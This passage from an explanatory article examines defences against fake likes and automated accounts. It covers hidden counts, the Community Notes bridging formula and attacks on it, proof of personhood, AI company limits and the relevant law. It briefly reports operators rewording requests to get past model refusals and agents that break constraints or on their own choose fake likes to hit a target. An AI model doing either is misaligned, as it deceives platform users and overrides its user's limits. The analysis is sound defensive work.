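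### Hiding or delaying counts

If the town's page hid the number of likes, residents could no longer take the 214 likes as a sign that the matter was settled. The music experiments suggest that hiding the number could help, but the petition experiment suggests that the benefit may be small. Maria's post could also stay at the top, because hiding the number doesn't change the ranking.

Hiding like counts also has drawbacks for honest users. The counts help people find a useful answer or notice that a warning has support, and researchers use them to detect sudden bursts of engagement. Hiding the names of the people who liked a post, as X has done since 2024, is a worse defense against manipulation than hiding the counts, because readers are still influenced by the number of likes but the public can no longer see which accounts they came from.

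A platform could instead wait to count likes or use them in ranking until it has had time to check them. An hour might be enough to reveal a pattern among the 200 accounts. Judging by Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment, the delay itself may not reduce the likes' effect much, so it is useful mainly if the platform identifies fake likes during that time.

Waiting for more ratings is a problem when information is urgent. Community Notes holds some notes for further ratings before displaying them, and Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. The same rule on a feed would slow down posts about a flood or a missing child.

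### Rewarding agreement between opposing sides

A *bridging* system favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Community Notes is the best-known example, and Meta uses the same core method for its version. The software models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that usually corresponds to political leaning, and their product is high when the two lean the same way. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after the software has allowed for generosity and leaning. X normally displays a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

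Suppose somebody writes a note about the bypass. Supporters of the road, at +0.5 on the scale, all rate it 1, while opponents, at −0.5, give it an average of 0.1. We would expect a neutral rater to give it 0.55, halfway between the two. If μ is 0.17 and the raters are of average generosity, i_n is 0.55 − 0.17 = 0.38, so the note stays hidden. Another 200 supporters who all rate it 1 would put the note far ahead in an ordinary vote count, but they wouldn't change this result, because the supporters' average is already 1. The real calculation includes adjustments that this example leaves out.

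Operators can get around this if some of their accounts appear to belong to each side. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, used X's public data to estimate how many notes are vulnerable to this tactic. Up to 10.7% of notes with scores below the median could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The figure was 7.0% when the researchers limited the accounts to positions that their simulated accounts had reached. Notes close to the threshold were much easier to move, and none of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be moved above it with so few ratings.

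The researchers estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, of which $30 is for keeping ten accounts with phone numbers for a month and $0.50 is for the time spent rating. These results apply to the core formula without X's other safeguards. The researchers also assumed that no one else would respond, but on X a newly displayed note attracts more ratings and can stop being displayed.

X has since added a defence that may be useful well beyond Community Notes. It asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If that score is much lower than the ordinary one, X doesn't display the note. Operators can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked 1% of contributors, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample, raising the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. That estimate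 comes from the researchers' cost model, not from attacks on the live system.

A feed could use likes in the same way. Suppose the town's platform has 10,000 accounts, including the 200 automated ones, and shows Maria's post to 500 chosen at random. About ten of these would be automated. If 4% of the other 490 like the post, it gets about 20 sincere likes and 10 fake ones. The fake likes would still exaggerate the post's appeal, with 6% of the sample liking it instead of 4%, but by much less than adding 200 likes to 14. The drawback is that some people would see posts chosen to test the ranking instead of posts chosen for them.

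Bridging is less effective against people who want to suppress content. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters who made up about 20% of the total could suppress every helpful note with a particular leaning, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress nearly all of those notes. The researchers' data included about 1.15 million raters on X, so even 5% would mean more than 57,000 accounts. Suppressing a whole side therefore takes far more accounts than promoting one note. A sharp fall in the number of notes published from one side could also reveal the attack.

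The method also left 30–40% of helpful notes hidden in those simulations even when there were no bad raters and conditions were fairly favourable. A feed that ranked posts this way might place both Maria's and Tom's posts low, since each argues for one side. It could rank a timetable for the council meeting above either argument. Such a feed might be pleasant to read, but it wouldn't help anyone decide about the road.

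### Proof of personhood

All these defences would be easier if each person could have only one account. *Proof of personhood* requires people to show that they are real and haven't already registered. In the more careful designs, an organisation checks each person once and issues a digital credential. The person can then prove to a platform that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. Each platform receives a different code for the same person, so it can refuse a second account but can't track the person across sites.

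Cryptography can protect the credential, but the first check needs something hard to fake, such as a passport or a scan of the body. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises. A leaked iris scan is harder to replace than a leaked password. People without documents may be unable to register, and anyone with a good reason to hide from the authorities has to trust the organisation that does the checking.

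A credential also proves only that a person exists, not that the person decided what to like. An operator could pay people to lend their credentials. If 200 people agreed for €5 each, the likes under Maria's post would cost €1,000 instead of the few euros that 200 Instagram or X accounts cost in 2025. That price would put off many small buyers, but probably not a company with millions at stake in the road. Proof of personhood would not stop 200 residents' personal assistants from all liking the same post, because each account would belong to a different real person.

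### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can refuse requests for manipulation, close the accounts of customers who persist, and limit what their agents do on social media. Refusals are only a partial defence, because operators can reword their requests, as the Malaysian operator did. Liking a post also looks innocent, so a model may have no reason to refuse unless it can see the other 199 accounts.

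A company could require its agent to ask the user before each like, as X's developer rules already do in effect. This would prevent the agent from quietly liking hundreds of posts, but it would make the agent less useful to people who find touchscreens difficult to use. Letting users approve a limited number of likes on a particular subject in advance might be a reasonable compromise.

These limits can't stop an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers or uses an ordinary script. They should work best when nobody wanted fake engagement. If Maria asks for 200 likes by Friday, an agent that won't use fake accounts can tell her that it may miss the target. Li and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they broke a constraint to reach a target, so how companies train and deploy an agent could matter a good deal.

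### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule applies to both sellers and buyers of fake engagement. *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bans selling indicators that the seller knew or should have known were fake, if individuals or businesses could use them to "materially misrepresent their influence or importance for a commercial purpose". A buyer breaks the rule only if the indicators do misrepresent the buyer's influence in this way. Before the rule existed, the FTC had brought a case against Devumi, which sold fake followers, views and likes. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that the rule adds the possibility of civil penalties.

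A builder who bought followers for the company's own page would be an obvious target of the rule. The likes under Maria's post fit it less well. The builder's motive may be commercial, but the likes exaggerate Maria's importance, not the builder's. A campaign group that bought the same likes for political reasons might have no commercial purpose. The seller could be easier to pursue, because the rule only requires that customers could use its likes commercially. False reports against Tom's post seem to fall outside the rule, since BCLP's list of indicators consists of publicly visible things like followers, views, likes and shares.

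Legal responsibility is harder to judge when an agent chooses by itself to use fake likes. If a shop owner asked only for more followers, a court might have to decide whether she should have known how her agent would get them.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to such things as elections and public debate. They must consider deliberate manipulation of their service, including through fake accounts and automation. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing how they rank content. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

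The act doesn't set a minimum share of fake accounts or likes that a platform has to remove, so TikTok's 4% in the NATO centre's test isn't automatically a breach. A platform could argue that it reduces the weight of fake likes without deleting the accounts, but it would need to show regulators evidence. The test results also provide little evidence that the law explains which platforms improved. VKontakte, which the Commission has not designated as a very large platform, made the largest gain in deleting accounts, from 2% to 96%. Instagram and TikTok, both designated, deleted the smallest shares.

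Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act concern the artificial images, audio, video and text that AI systems produce, so they don't cover likes. The closest fit is the duty on companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious.

It is debatable whether an agent that only likes posts interacts with anyone. Maria might get a notification that "Daniel" liked her post, which looks like contact between two people. But there is no conversation, and the residents who see only the total have no contact with the agent. The duty probably doesn't cover them, and even a broad reading might require the agent to be identified only to Maria. The user of a personal assistant already knows it is an AI system, but the neighbours who see its likes may not.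 A platform could show them separate totals, such as "14 people and 200 automated accounts", but none of these three laws clearly requires it to.
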